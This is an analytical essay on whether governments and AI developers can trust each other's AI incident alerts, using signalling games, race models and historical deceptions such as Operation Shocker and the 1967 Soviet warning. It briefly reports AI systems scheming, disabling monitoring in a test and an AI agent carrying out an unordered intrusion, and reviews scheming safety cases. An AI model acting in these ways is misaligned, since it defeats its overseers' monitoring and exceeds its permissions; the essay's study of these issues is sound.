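Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the sender's role. They gave the models the true number, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. Unless told to use levels, the models mostly reported the true number plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. At a bias of 0.12, messages scored an average of 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), while the theory predicts 0.18. That average excludes one model that often broke the format rules.

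A recipient who knows how much a sender exaggerates in this way can subtract the excess and recover the true number. The recipient in the experiment could do this because it was a statistical program that had learned from many of the same model's messages, matched with the true numbers. Two governments with a new channel would have no such record. The models also had no reason to be vague, because vagueness would have increased their own losses against this recipient. When told how many levels the theory allows, the four reasoning models often gave exactly the intervals it predicts, so the results don't show that an AI system drafting alerts would stay candid if vagueness were advantageous.

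### When silence reveals what a sender is hiding

A sender can mislead without stating anything false. Suppose it holds a test report that rates a fault's severity from 0 to 1. It can show the report or withhold it, but it can't forge one. It wants the recipient to think the fault is as severe as possible.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that such a sender will eventually show everything. If every sender withheld its report, the recipient would assume an average severity of 0.5. A sender whose report said 0.8 would then gain by showing it, as would every other sender with a figure above 0.5. Only senders with lower figures would stay silent, so the recipient would lower its estimate for silent senders to 0.25. Senders with figures between 0.25 and 0.5 would then show theirs, the estimate would fall to 0.125, and so on until only a sender with a report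 of 0 had nothing to gain by showing it. Economists call this process unravelling.

Withholding evidence weakens the sender's case, whatever that case is. If a rival raises an alarm without showing a test report, the omission suggests that the fault is mild. The same omission by a developer claiming its model is safe suggests that the model is dangerous.

Being able to prove something can even be a disadvantage. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an attacker doesn't know whether a defender is strong or weak, and an AI system can verifiably reveal which. When the defender is strong, the AI reveals it and the attacker stays away. But the attacker can then infer from the AI's silence that a defender is weak, and on average the defender does worse than without the AI. A government could have a similar reason to avoid a channel for proving that its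 systems were working properly, since any month without proof would look like an admission that they weren't.

Unravelling depends on the recipient knowing that the report exists. In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that senders can otherwise gain by withholding low figures. Suppose 75 of 100 senders have a report, the other 25 have none, and the recipient can't tell which are which. Senders with figures above one third show them. The remaining 25 senders with reports stay silent, and their figures average one sixth. The 25 without reports are also silent, and their incidents have an average severity of one half. The recipient therefore takes silence to mean one third, the midpoint of the two averages. A sender with a figure below one third does better by saying nothing.

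Unravelling therefore stops partway, and senders withhold the most reassuring third of the reports. If 90 of the 100 senders had reports, the cutoff would fall from 0.33 to 0.24, because silence would be harder to excuse. A rule requiring developers to run and record certain tests would have the same effect. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts the Basel III banking rules to AI, goes further and proposes requiring laboratories to publish safety-evaluation results and incident counts.

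### Two alarming tests out of ten

A developer could exploit the same uncertainty by reporting only some of its test results. Suppose it runs ten tests on a type of model that its rival also uses, and only two give alarming results. It sends the rival full, accurate records of those two tests and doesn't mention the other eight.

To see how much the omission matters, suppose the test results are independent, and each has a 50% chance of being alarming if the hazard is real and a 10% chance if it is not. As in the alert game, the recipient starts with a 10% prior that the hazard is real and should pause if its posterior reaches 20%. Each alarming result multiplies the odds of a hazard by 5 (50 ÷ 10), and each clean result multiplies them by about 0.56 (50 ÷ 90).

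| Tests actually run | Alarming | Clean | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 74% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 46% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 21% |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 8% |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2.5% |

A recipient who believed that the sender had run only two tests would put the probability at 74% and pause. The complete record would lower it to 2.5%, a quarter of the recipient's estimate before the alert. By leaving out the other tests, the sender has made reassuring evidence look alarming, even though every statement in the alert is true.

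The trick would fail if the recipient knew that the sender had run ten tests. The recipient would assume that the sender had shown every alarming result, conclude that the other eight tests were clean, and arrive at 2.5% without seeing them. Disclosing the number of tests would reveal nothing about how the model works, but here that number matters more than the detailed records of the two alarming tests.

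Omitting clean results matters much less if the tests rarely find anything. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a single harmful result with a clean set of tests as evidence. If harmful results are twice as common in a dangerous system as in an acceptable one, a single harmful result doubles the odds of danger however rare such results are, but a clean set of tests becomes weaker evidence of safety as they become rarer. Suppose each test had a 2% chance of producing a harmful result in a dangerous system and a 1% chance in an acceptable one. Two harmful results alone would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 31%, and adding eight clean ones would lower it only to 29%. A recipient therefore also needs to know how often each test would produce a harmful result if the system were dangerous.

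Requiring raw evidence doesn't stop people from choosing which evidence to show. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) scores public reports of AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its instructions give any report without a transcript a score of 0 and warn against counting a user's alarmed tone as evidence. These rules screen out unsupported claims and some exaggeration, but someone who ran the same prompt a thousand times and posted the one disturbing reply would still have a genuine transcript. The instructions partly address this by treating behaviour in normal use as more concerning than behaviour a user deliberately provoked.

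### Warnings between two racing laboratories

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines exaggerated risks and selected evidence in a race between AI developers. It models two laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other. The paper starts from the premise that a race makes warnings look manipulative. If each laboratory suspects the other of inflating the risk, even evidence of an imminent danger may not persuade them to act together.

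The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap." Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. In the trap, each laboratory sets too high a risk threshold for acting because it fears losing its place in the race, and even compelling warnings don't lead to coordinated safety work.

A variation on the alert game, separate from the paper's model, shows how such a trap could arise. Suppose each laboratory faces a hazard that would reduce its payoff by 100, and can avoid it by pausing, which reduces its payoff by 20. A laboratory that pauses alone loses another 40 because its rival pulls ahead, and one that carries on while its rival pauses gains 10. If the rival carries on, a laboratory that pauses loses 60 in total, so pausing is worthwhile only if the hazard has a probability of at least 60%. If the rival pauses, pausing is worthwhile if the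 probability is at least 30%.

When the probability is between 30% and 60%, each laboratory does best to copy the other. If evidence puts the probability at 50% while both are racing, neither stops, although each loses 50 on average by continuing and would lose only 20 if both paused. The same evidence would keep them paused if they had already stopped. A warning would have to raise the probability to 60% to start a pause, but the pause would then last until the probability fell below 30%.

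In other models, too, racing laboratories require a larger safety gain before they accept a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between three laboratories in which going at full speed has a 75% probability of causing a catastrophe. A racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the reduction that a common rule for all three would require. If the probability of catastrophe is 25%, the multiple is 6.9, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed danger. The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whereas surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

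Rivals can avoid this kind of trap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates the level of risk at which a country would pause even if its rival kept going. The leader and the laggard have different thresholds, which depend on the gap between them. In one of the paper's four scenarios, the leader is likely to win but fears catastrophe enough to pause. A strong and believable enough warning can therefore lead a country to pause without any promise from its rival. If the risk is below both countries' thresholds, they continue to race.

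### How suspicion spreads to complete evidence

The ICML paper's second result is that senders who disclose evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. The ten-test example shows how badly this loss of trust can hurt a sender that has hidden nothing.

Suppose a candid developer runs only two tests, both give alarming results, and it reports them. A recipient that trusted the developer completely would put the probability of a hazard at 74%. But this recipient thinks the developer may have run ten tests and hidden eight clean results, so its estimate is lower.

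| Chance that the sender runs ten tests and shows only the alarming ones | Probability of a hazard after two alarming results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 14% |

Once the recipient's suspicion exceeds about 37%, the probability drops below 20% and the recipient carries on. Suspicion lowers the probability this much because a sender that runs enough tests on a safe system can easily get two alarms. Ten tests on a safe system will produce exactly two alarming results 19% of the time, while two tests will produce two only 1% of the time. If a developer is caught hiding clean results once, its rival could therefore ignore its next report, even if that report is complete.

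### How close to verification a rival must come

The ICML paper concludes that a warning can be as credible as possible only if rivals are close to verifying the evidence for themselves. But a warning may not need to be that credible, since a recipient needs only enough confidence to justify its response.

Suppose a recipient initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender is hiding tests. The sender then passes a check that sometimes catches hidden tests and never accuses a candid sender.

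| Chance that the check catches hidden tests | Probability of a hazard after the sender passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 42% | 20% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 99% | 70% |
| 100% | 74% |

The example supports the paper's claim about maximum credibility. Even a check that catches hidden tests 90% of the time leaves the probability at 49%, far below 74%. But the recipient in the alert game should pause once the probability reaches 20%, which is possible even with a check that misses more than half of selective senders. If pausing meant a loss of 50 instead of 20, the recipient would need a posterior of 50% to pause, and the check would have to catch slightly more than 90% of selective senders. A long halt with large losses therefore requires nearly complete verification, but a precautionary pause does not.

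*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that imperfect checks can be enough. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Because mutual restraint is so much better for both than a race, verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". But the argument relies on both sides already believing that the race is extremely dangerous, and a recipient that doubts a warning may not yet believe this.

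More transparency can delay a response. A race model quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026) examines how quickly each company can detect that a rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first discourage early stopping, because a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Companies stop early again only when detection is fast enough. The model covers checks on a rival's conduct rather than on its warning evidence, but a recipient that expects good evidence soon could have the same reason to wait.

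The check in the table can reveal hidden tests, but not whether the disclosed tests were sound. A developer could have chosen prompts that would make almost any model misbehave, and an accurate count of its tests would then be little help. The paper's requirement of near-verification is most persuasive here, because the recipient may have to reproduce the result on its own systems to find out whether the test measures a real hazard.

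### Scoring a warning

The ICML paper also assesses how strategy-proof current early warning systems are. A system is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting to it. The paper then sketches a simple way to score such warnings, which builds on an existing safety case about AI scheming. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) outline three arguments that could be used in a safety case about scheming: that the system cannot scheme, that it could not cause serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried.

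A safety case gives a recipient something definite to compare a warning with. A general warning such as "Our model is deceiving us" is hard to assess. The warning "Our model disabled its monitoring in a test where we had predicted that it couldn't" contradicts a particular step in the safety case's argument, and a rival that relies on the same step can judge what the failure would mean for its own model.

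Turning that judgement into a number is harder. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers weighed the evidence that a Google DeepMind model was incapable of scheming. They considered likelihood ratios, the multipliers in the ten-test example, but did not publish point estimates in their main text. They thought the required probabilities were highly subjective, the evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

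Those reviewers had no evident stake in a race. A rival could choose the probabilities that produced the score it wanted, or count two versions of the same test as independent evidence. A scoring procedure based only on what the sender submits would also score two alarming results the same whether the sender had run two tests or ten.

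## What a sender could gain from a false or misleading alert

In the alert game, the sender's only motive for lying was that it gained whenever its rival paused. A government or developer could have other aims, some of which require the recipient to believe much less.

| Aim | What the recipient must believe |
|---|---|
| Make a rival pause | The hazard is likely enough, and relevant enough to its own systems, to justify stopping work |
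| Divert its research | A particular line of research is promising, or dangerous enough to need study |
| Learn from its questions and reactions | The alert might be true |
| Turn it against a third party | The third party caused the incident or is about to attack |
| Pass off a deliberate act as an accident | Nobody ordered what the system did |
| Exhaust its attention | Each alert is worth checking |

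The cases below come from espionage, a military crisis and covert online propaganda, and none is an AI incident alert from one government to another. They illustrate how such deceptions can succeed or fail, but not how often governments would attempt them through an AI channel.

### Making a rival pause

A false alarm keeps a rival paused only until the rival stops believing it. While paused, the rival can test its own models, and each clean result lowers its estimate of the probability that the hazard is real. Suppose an alert has raised that probability to 47%, and each test has a 50% chance of an alarming result if the hazard is real and a 10% chance if it is not. Three clean tests would reduce the probability to 13%, and the recipient in the alert game would go back to work. False alarms are hardest to expose when they concern faults that rarely show up in testing. If the chances were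 2% and 1% instead, the recipient would need about 125 clean tests before going back to work.

An alert about a hazard is also a claim about what the sender can build. A developer that reports that a model escaped from a secure laboratory is telling its rival that it has a model capable of doing so, and the rival may respond by speeding up its own development.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) analyses how such information affects risk-taking. In its model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with some level of research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit, and the state with the higher performance is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is a 20% chance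 of a disaster that harms both states equally.

Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η (eta) measures enmity. The other important quantity is decisiveness, which determines how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In a perfectly decisive race, the state that performs better always wins. If both states also know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

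safety = capability gap ÷ η, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8 and accepts a 20% risk of disaster. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80% risk. Suppose a sender tries to slow down a leader that is 0.4 ahead with a false alert about a remarkably capable escaped model, and the alert convinces the leader that it is only 0.1 ahead. If the leader chose its safety level by the same formula, the alert would quadruple the risk of a disaster that would also harm the sender.

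A true alert about such a model could have the same effect. But knowing more about each other can also make rivals safer, because states that discover a wide gap in capabilities compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. With the values they plot, public knowledge becomes riskier at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

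One of their historical examples is a bluff that made a rival build faster. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force also believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when Washington learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The bluff may well have contributed to the build-up, but it cannot explain all of it, because most of the growth came after Washington learned the truth. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000.

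### The campaigns against American data centres

A government could also try to slow a rival by alarming the rival's public. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. The first group's operators posed as Americans and produced comments and cartoons blaming AI data centres for rising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. Their posts on X appeared alongside links to genuine news stories about electricity prices, so the clearest deception was about the operators' identity.

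The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to X accounts that had claimed since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been exposed. OpenAI says this claim was entirely false. It resembled an incident alert, but the accounts addressed the public and hid who was behind them. A government using an official channel can't hide its identity this way, so the recipient at least knows whose motives to consider.

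Neither campaign seems to have achieved much. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far influence operations spread. Category One means the activity stayed on one platform and didn't spread beyond its own network. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and it found no sign that genuine accounts with large followings had repeated the claims about user data. OpenAI didn't publish counts of views or replies. But its finding of little engagement is more believable because it needs data centres and could benefit from blaming opposition to them on China.

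Suspicion of foreign influence can hurt people who raise honest objections. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours sanctions on Chinese influence contractors, describes calls in Congress for investigations. Brett Guthrie, chair of the House energy committee, urged the Trump administration to examine whether groups linked to China were fuelling resistance to AI infrastructure. Americans who oppose a local data centre for their own reasons may now find it harder to be taken seriously, even though OpenAI saw no sign that the China-linked campaigns had shifted public opinion.

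### Diverting a rival's research

A sender could gain from an alert that names a false cause, because a rival might waste time investigating it. If a developer falsely blamed an incident on a particular training method, a rival that used the method might assign its best researchers to look for a fault that doesn't exist. They might search for months before giving up, because failing to find a fault does not prove that there isn't one.

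The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) tried to divert Soviet weapons research in Operation Shocker, which began in 1959. Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant, pretended for more than two decades to be selling secrets to Soviet intelligence. He first established his credibility with genuine data, and by 1964 he was in a position to steer Soviet research towards a nerve agent that the Americans thought nobody could make stable enough for a weapon. He eventually handed over more than 4,000 documents about it, mixing real research with invented results.

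The journalist David Wise described the operation in his book *Cassidy's Run*. According to Kirkus Reviews, a secret Pentagon committee vetted everything Cassidy passed on. The Publishers Weekly review (2000) credits the operation with exposing ten spies. Two FBI agents died in a plane crash while following one of the suspects.

The effect on Soviet chemists is much less certain. American officials hoped the chemists would waste years on a dead end. In *Cassidy's Run* (2000), Wise implies that the false material may instead have contributed to Novichok, a group of highly lethal nerve agents that the Soviet Union did develop. The publisher, Penguin Random House, writes only that the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create such a weapon. Neither the wasted years nor the link to Novichok has been established.

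Another American deception raises the same doubt. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who secretly worked for the FBI, falsely told Moscow that the United States was continuing the biological weapons programme it had publicly ended. This may have been one reason the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. Nearly all the scientists in the Soviet programme still believed into the 1990s that they were matching an American effort. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether US intelligence had been "a little too clever".

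Diversion can backfire even if the recipient never discovers the lie. The sender may be wrong that a method is hopeless, and its rival may make it work. A rival that thinks it has fallen behind may invest in the very capability the sender fears. The sender may also have to reveal a good deal of real information to make the lie convincing. Cassidy's handlers had to give away real secrets, and an AI developer might have to disclose real technical details.

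### Learning from the rival's questions and reactions

The Americans running Cassidy could also learn what Soviet agents did not yet know from the questions they asked him, according to Kirkus Reviews. An AI developer could learn about a rival from the questions it asked about a false or misleading alert, even if the rival only thought the alert might be true.

For example, a sender might think there is a 50% chance that its rival uses a certain training method. It sends an alert about a fault in models trained that way. If a rival that uses the method asks a detailed question about it 60% of the time, and one that doesn't use it asks 10% of the time, a question raises the sender's estimate to 86%. If no question comes, the estimate falls to 31%. The rival's actions can be just as revealing. If the rival suspends one project within hours of the alert, the sender can guess which project the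 alert concerned.

A recipient can protect itself by sending the same list of questions after every alert, whether or not the fault could affect its own systems. A sender that saw a 50% chance that the recipient was affected would then learn nothing from the questions, and its estimate would stay at 50%. General questions often get general answers, though, so a recipient with a real problem might need to ask something more specific and accept that doing so reveals information.

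Even if an alert proves true, the sender may have sent it to learn about the recipient, since a true alert reveals as much about the recipient as a false one. The sender may also use what it learns in ways that harm both sides. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leader that discovers its rival is close behind cuts back on its own safety to stay ahead.

### Turning the recipient against a third party

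A false alert can also accuse a third party. The sender gains if two competitors then direct their efforts against each other, or if the recipient turns to the sender for protection.

On 13 May 1967, the Soviet Union falsely warned Egypt that Israel was preparing to attack Syria. Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* reconstructs the warning from Egyptian records and interviews. The warning described about 11 Israeli brigades and reached Cairo through at least three channels. Soviet officials told Anwar Sadat, the speaker of Egypt's parliament, while he was in Moscow, and the information also came through Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry.

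Outsiders could check the claim, as they could when Russia alleged in 2022 that Ukraine was preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb". In 1967, UN observers confirmed that there were no troop concentrations on either side of the Israeli–Syrian line, according to a Secretary-General's report reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)*. By then, Egypt was already acting. President Gamal Abdel Nasser mobilised his army, demanded that UN peacekeepers leave the Sinai and, on 22 May, announced the closure of the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June and defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria within six days.

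The CIA's *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970), a secret study released in 2017, concluded that the false report triggered Nasser's mobilisation and backfired on Moscow. Soviet officials had told the Egyptians to be prepared but stay calm, but the Egyptians acted on the report and ignored the advice. A similar accusation in October 1966 had worked out better for Moscow. A UN investigation did not support it, but within a month Egypt and Syria signed a defence pact, bringing them closer as Moscow had wanted. The UN's finding evidently did not stop a similar accusation from causing trouble in 1967.

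Historians still disagree about what Moscow intended. CIA analysts found the motive unclear, but thought the Soviets probably either disbelieved the story or had invented it, perhaps to frighten Syria into restraint or to push Egypt into a commitment that would deter Israel. They also thought Israel might have started the rumour. *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967* (Ginor, 2003) argues that Soviet leaders approved deliberate disinformation to provoke a war in which they could intervene. Elbahtimy doubts this. Egyptian minutes from 26 May show the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, telling visiting officials that "what you achieved is enough". Soviet restraint at that point fits poorly with a plan for war, but it does not show whether the officials who sent the original warning believed it.

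It is also uncertain whether Nasser believed the report. According to the CIA, he apparently did, but the historian Benny Morris writes that Nasser checked it, found it was false and still repeated it to the Egyptian public. If Morris is right, the report mattered because it gave Nasser a justification for what he wanted to do. A government that already wants to confront a third country could use a false AI alert in the same way, and disproving the alert to that government would not stop it.

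### Provocation by a sender nobody trusts

Egypt had some reason to believe the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier. But a sender that both sides know to be a troublemaker can still set them against each other. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) shows how this can happen with cheap talk.

Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to act aggressively or peacefully. Neither knows how averse the other is to aggression. A third player, the provocateur, knows how averse A is and wants A to be aggressive, but would prefer B to stay peaceful. It can only make a public statement, and everyone knows what it wants.

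The following numbers fit their model. If both countries are peaceful, each gets 0. A country that stays peaceful while the other is aggressive loses 0.7. The only aggressor gains 0.2. An aggressive country also bears its private cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A country therefore does best by being aggressive if its private cost is at most 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the chance that the other will be aggressive. Without a provocateur, each country is aggressive 40% of the time.

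With a provocateur, the game can go as follows:

1. The provocateur speaks out only when A's cost is between about 0.42 and 0.55. A country in this range would have stayed peaceful, but it will turn aggressive if it is sufficiently afraid of B.
2. B hears the statement and expects A to be aggressive. It becomes aggressive too, unless its own cost is above 0.7.
3. A now faces a 70% chance of aggression from B, so it becomes aggressive, as B expected.

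A learns nothing from the statement, since it already knows its own cost, and reacts only because it expects B to react. The provocateur's silence also does harm, because when B hears nothing, it can rule out the range of costs in which A would have stayed peaceful without a provocateur. B therefore becomes slightly more suspicious of A, and A of B.

| | No provocateur | With a provocateur |
|---|---|---|
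| A is aggressive | 40% | 55% |
| B is aggressive | 40% | 48% |
| Both are aggressive | 16% | 28% |
| Both are peaceful | 36% | 25% |

A and B would both be better off without the provocateur, but they can't easily agree to ignore it because, like the stag hunters, each would urge the other to stay calm whatever it planned to do itself. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who doesn't respond to a provocation may look weak at home. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the provocateur, but it can disappear if leaders gain enough popularity by responding aggressively.

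The provocateur takes a risk if it doesn't know how reluctant A is to act aggressively, because A may stay peaceful while B turns aggressive. The manipulation also depends on each side becoming more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other. If each would back down instead, a hawkish provocateur could not manipulate them with words.

The statement also has to be public, because the provocateur influences A by provoking B. In this model, a confidential alert to one government would be useless for provocation, but a public accusation or a leaked alert could work. Suppose a third country announced that an American AI model had attacked Chinese power companies. Officials in Beijing might doubt the story and still worry that Washington expected them to retaliate. A direct channel would let the two governments talk before either acted. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that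 two countries in this kind of game could reduce conflict by sending each other messages, although that version had no provocateur.

### Passing off a deliberate act as an accident

A government that breaks into a rival's computers can now offer a new excuse, that an AI agent did it without being told to. Its alert could describe the intrusion and its severity accurately and be false only about the cause. A rival that accepted this excuse might just repair the damage, whereas it might have retaliated against a deliberate attack.

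The excuse would be hard to disprove because the sender would hold the records of its model's instructions, as in the Australian case. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI ordered the Medicare intrusion, but a government that had ordered such an intrusion could describe it in much the same words.

How far a recipient should believe a rival's claim that an intrusion was accidental depends on how often the rival would say the same about a deliberate one. Suppose a rival's AI agents carry out 100 intrusions, of which 70 are accidents and 30 are deliberate, and the rival reports 56 of the accidents. If it also reports 6 of the deliberate intrusions as accidents and keeps the rest secret, a report of an accident lowers the probability that the intrusion was deliberate from 30% to about 10%. If it reports 24 of the deliberate intrusions as accidents, the probability stays at 30%,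 and the recipient learns nothing about the cause from the report.

The timing of an alert helps indicate whether the intrusion was accidental or deliberate. An intruder that wants to keep stealing data has a strong reason to stay silent, because an alert leads the victim to fix the vulnerability. An unprompted alert sent while the intruder could still use its access is therefore fairly good evidence of an accident. An alert sent just after the victim has started investigating is much weaker evidence, because a deliberate intruder that expects to be discovered has little to lose by claiming it made a mistake. Even an early alert is not proof, because the intruder may already have taken everything it wanted.

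The recipient can also look at what the agent did. An intrusion looks more accidental if the agent moved through unrelated systems than if it copied a single valuable file and erased its tracks. But capable models can pursue a mistaken goal efficiently, so purposeful behaviour does not prove that a person ordered it. Repeated intrusions are harder to explain as accidents. One accidental intrusion into a defence ministry is plausible, but a government that reports a third in the same year would struggle to persuade the ministry that nobody had planned them.

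### Exhausting the rival's attention

Another purpose of Operation Shocker, according to Kirkus Reviews, was to keep Soviet agents busy so that they had less time to recruit real spies. A sender could similarly use false AI alerts to occupy the few specialists who can investigate them.

A sender can create a lot of work for a recipient with alerts that are far too unreliable to cause a pause. In the alert game, a recipient that discovers a real hazard and pauses loses 20 instead of 100, so the discovery reduces its loss by 80. If it loses 1 by running a reliable check, it should check any alert that has more than a 1.25% chance of being true. To pause without checking, it would need the alert to have a 20% chance of being true.

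False alerts do harm by taking up the time specialists need to check genuine ones. Suppose a government's specialists can check 10 alerts a month and normally receive four, all genuine, with three from allies and domestic laboratories and one from a rival. The rival then adds 36 false alerts. If the specialists can't tell the alerts apart and check 10 of the 40 at random, they will find only one of the four real hazards on average.

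The specialists could limit the damage by reserving time for each source. If they first checked the three alerts from allies and domestic laboratories, they would have seven checks left for the rival's 37 alerts and would find an average of 3.2 of the four real hazards. Most of the remaining loss would come from the rival's own true alert, which would have only a 19% chance of being checked. An agreed definition of a reportable incident would also help, because the specialists could set aside messages that did not meet it.

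Sending many alerts is also conspicuous. A sender that wanted to hide its purpose would have to send fewer, which would leave the recipient's specialists more time for other work. But a large number of alerts doesn't prove bad faith, since a cautious developer with sensitive monitoring could send many honest false alarms and exhaust the recipient without meaning to.

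## How reputation, penalties and shared costs deter false alerts

Lying is attractive in the alert game because a needless pause is worth 10 to the sender and a false alert costs it nothing. Suppose the sender now pays a penalty, F, whenever the recipient discovers that an alert was deceptive, and the recipient discovers each lie with probability d. A lie still gains the sender 10, but it costs dF on average. The sender therefore tells the truth if:

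dF ≥ 10

If a sender hopes to gain 10 by lying, a penalty of 20 is enough to deter it when half of all lies are discovered, but the penalty has to be 100 when only one in ten is. A truthful sender faces no penalty, provided that nobody mistakes its errors for lies.

Two companies in the same country could write such a penalty into a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. No court could readily enforce one between the United States and China, and Xinhua's report of the agreement on their channel mentions no penalty. But a recipient can punish the sender without anyone's help by no longer believing its alerts.

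### What a sender loses when its rival stops believing it

In the alert game, a truthful sender gains 1 per period on average if the recipient believes it and loses 3 if the recipient ignores it. The recipient's trust is therefore worth 4 a period. Suppose the recipient ignores every later alert once it has caught the sender in a lie. The loss starts in the next period, and the sender gives each period 0.8 times the weight of the one before. Economists call this number the discount factor. The lost trust costs:

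4 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 4 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 16

The discount factor can represent impatience, or the chance that the rivalry lasts another period. If that chance is 0.8 each period, the rivalry lasts four more periods on average, each worth 4 to the sender.

| Gain from one lie | Chance that the lie comes to light | Average cost in lost trust | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 4 | Yes |
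| 10 | 70% | 11.2 | No |
| 40 | 70% | 11.2 | Yes |
| 40 | 100% | 16 | Yes |

Lost trust alone deters a lie worth 10 once the chance of discovery reaches 62.5%, but it doesn't deter a lie worth 40 even if the recipient is certain to find out. Combining lost trust with a formal penalty reduces the penalty needed. At a 25% chance of discovery, a penalty of 24 would then deter a lie worth 10, whereas a penalty on its own would have to be 40.

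The political scientist Anne Sartori explains honest diplomacy in much this way in *The Might of the Pen* (2002). She models diplomacy as cheap talk in an endlessly repeated game, in which similar states face different situations over time. A state caught bluffing is less able to communicate, and less likely to get what it wants, in the near future. States can therefore have a selfish reason to be honest, because they want others to believe them the next time it matters.

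Temporary distrust deters lying less than permanent distrust does. If the recipient discovered every lie, it would have to ignore the sender for five periods to outweigh a gain of 10 from lying. If it discovered 70% of lies, it would have to ignore the sender for eleven. The recipient may not want to wait that long, because without usable alerts it loses 10 a period instead of 2, an added loss twice as large as the sender's. A sender that expects its rival to forgive early has less to fear from lying.

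A lie could also damage trust outside the AI channel. According to ABC News, the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. If a false AI alert made Beijing doubt what Washington told it in a military crisis, Washington would lose more than 16. But a government that ignored military warnings to punish a lie about AI would endanger itself, so the sender might doubt that it would do so.

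Some experimental evidence suggests that people give up immediate gains to protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint venture in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns and often stood to gain more from investment than they did. Leaders could only make recommendations, which were cheap talk. They sometimes did not advise followers to invest even when that advice might have been profitable.

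### Telling the truth now to lie later

A good record does not prove that a sender is honest. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. That someone can show reliability only through conduct, and so becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information. Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness* that in this kind of model, an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Joseph Cassidy's handlers did much the same when they had him give Soviet intelligence genuine data before the false research.

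A clean record is stronger evidence of honesty the more often a dishonest sender would have lied by then. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender is honest, slightly below the 56% it needs before it will act on an alert. Four periods then pass without a hazard, and the sender raises no false alarm. The recipient's confidence rises to 94% if a dishonest sender would have lied in half of such periods. If it would have lied in only 5% of them, because it was waiting for a better opportunity, confidence rises to just 55% and the recipient should still ignore the next alert. Years of accurate reports about minor faults may therefore be weak evidence that the sender is honest when it requests a six-month halt.

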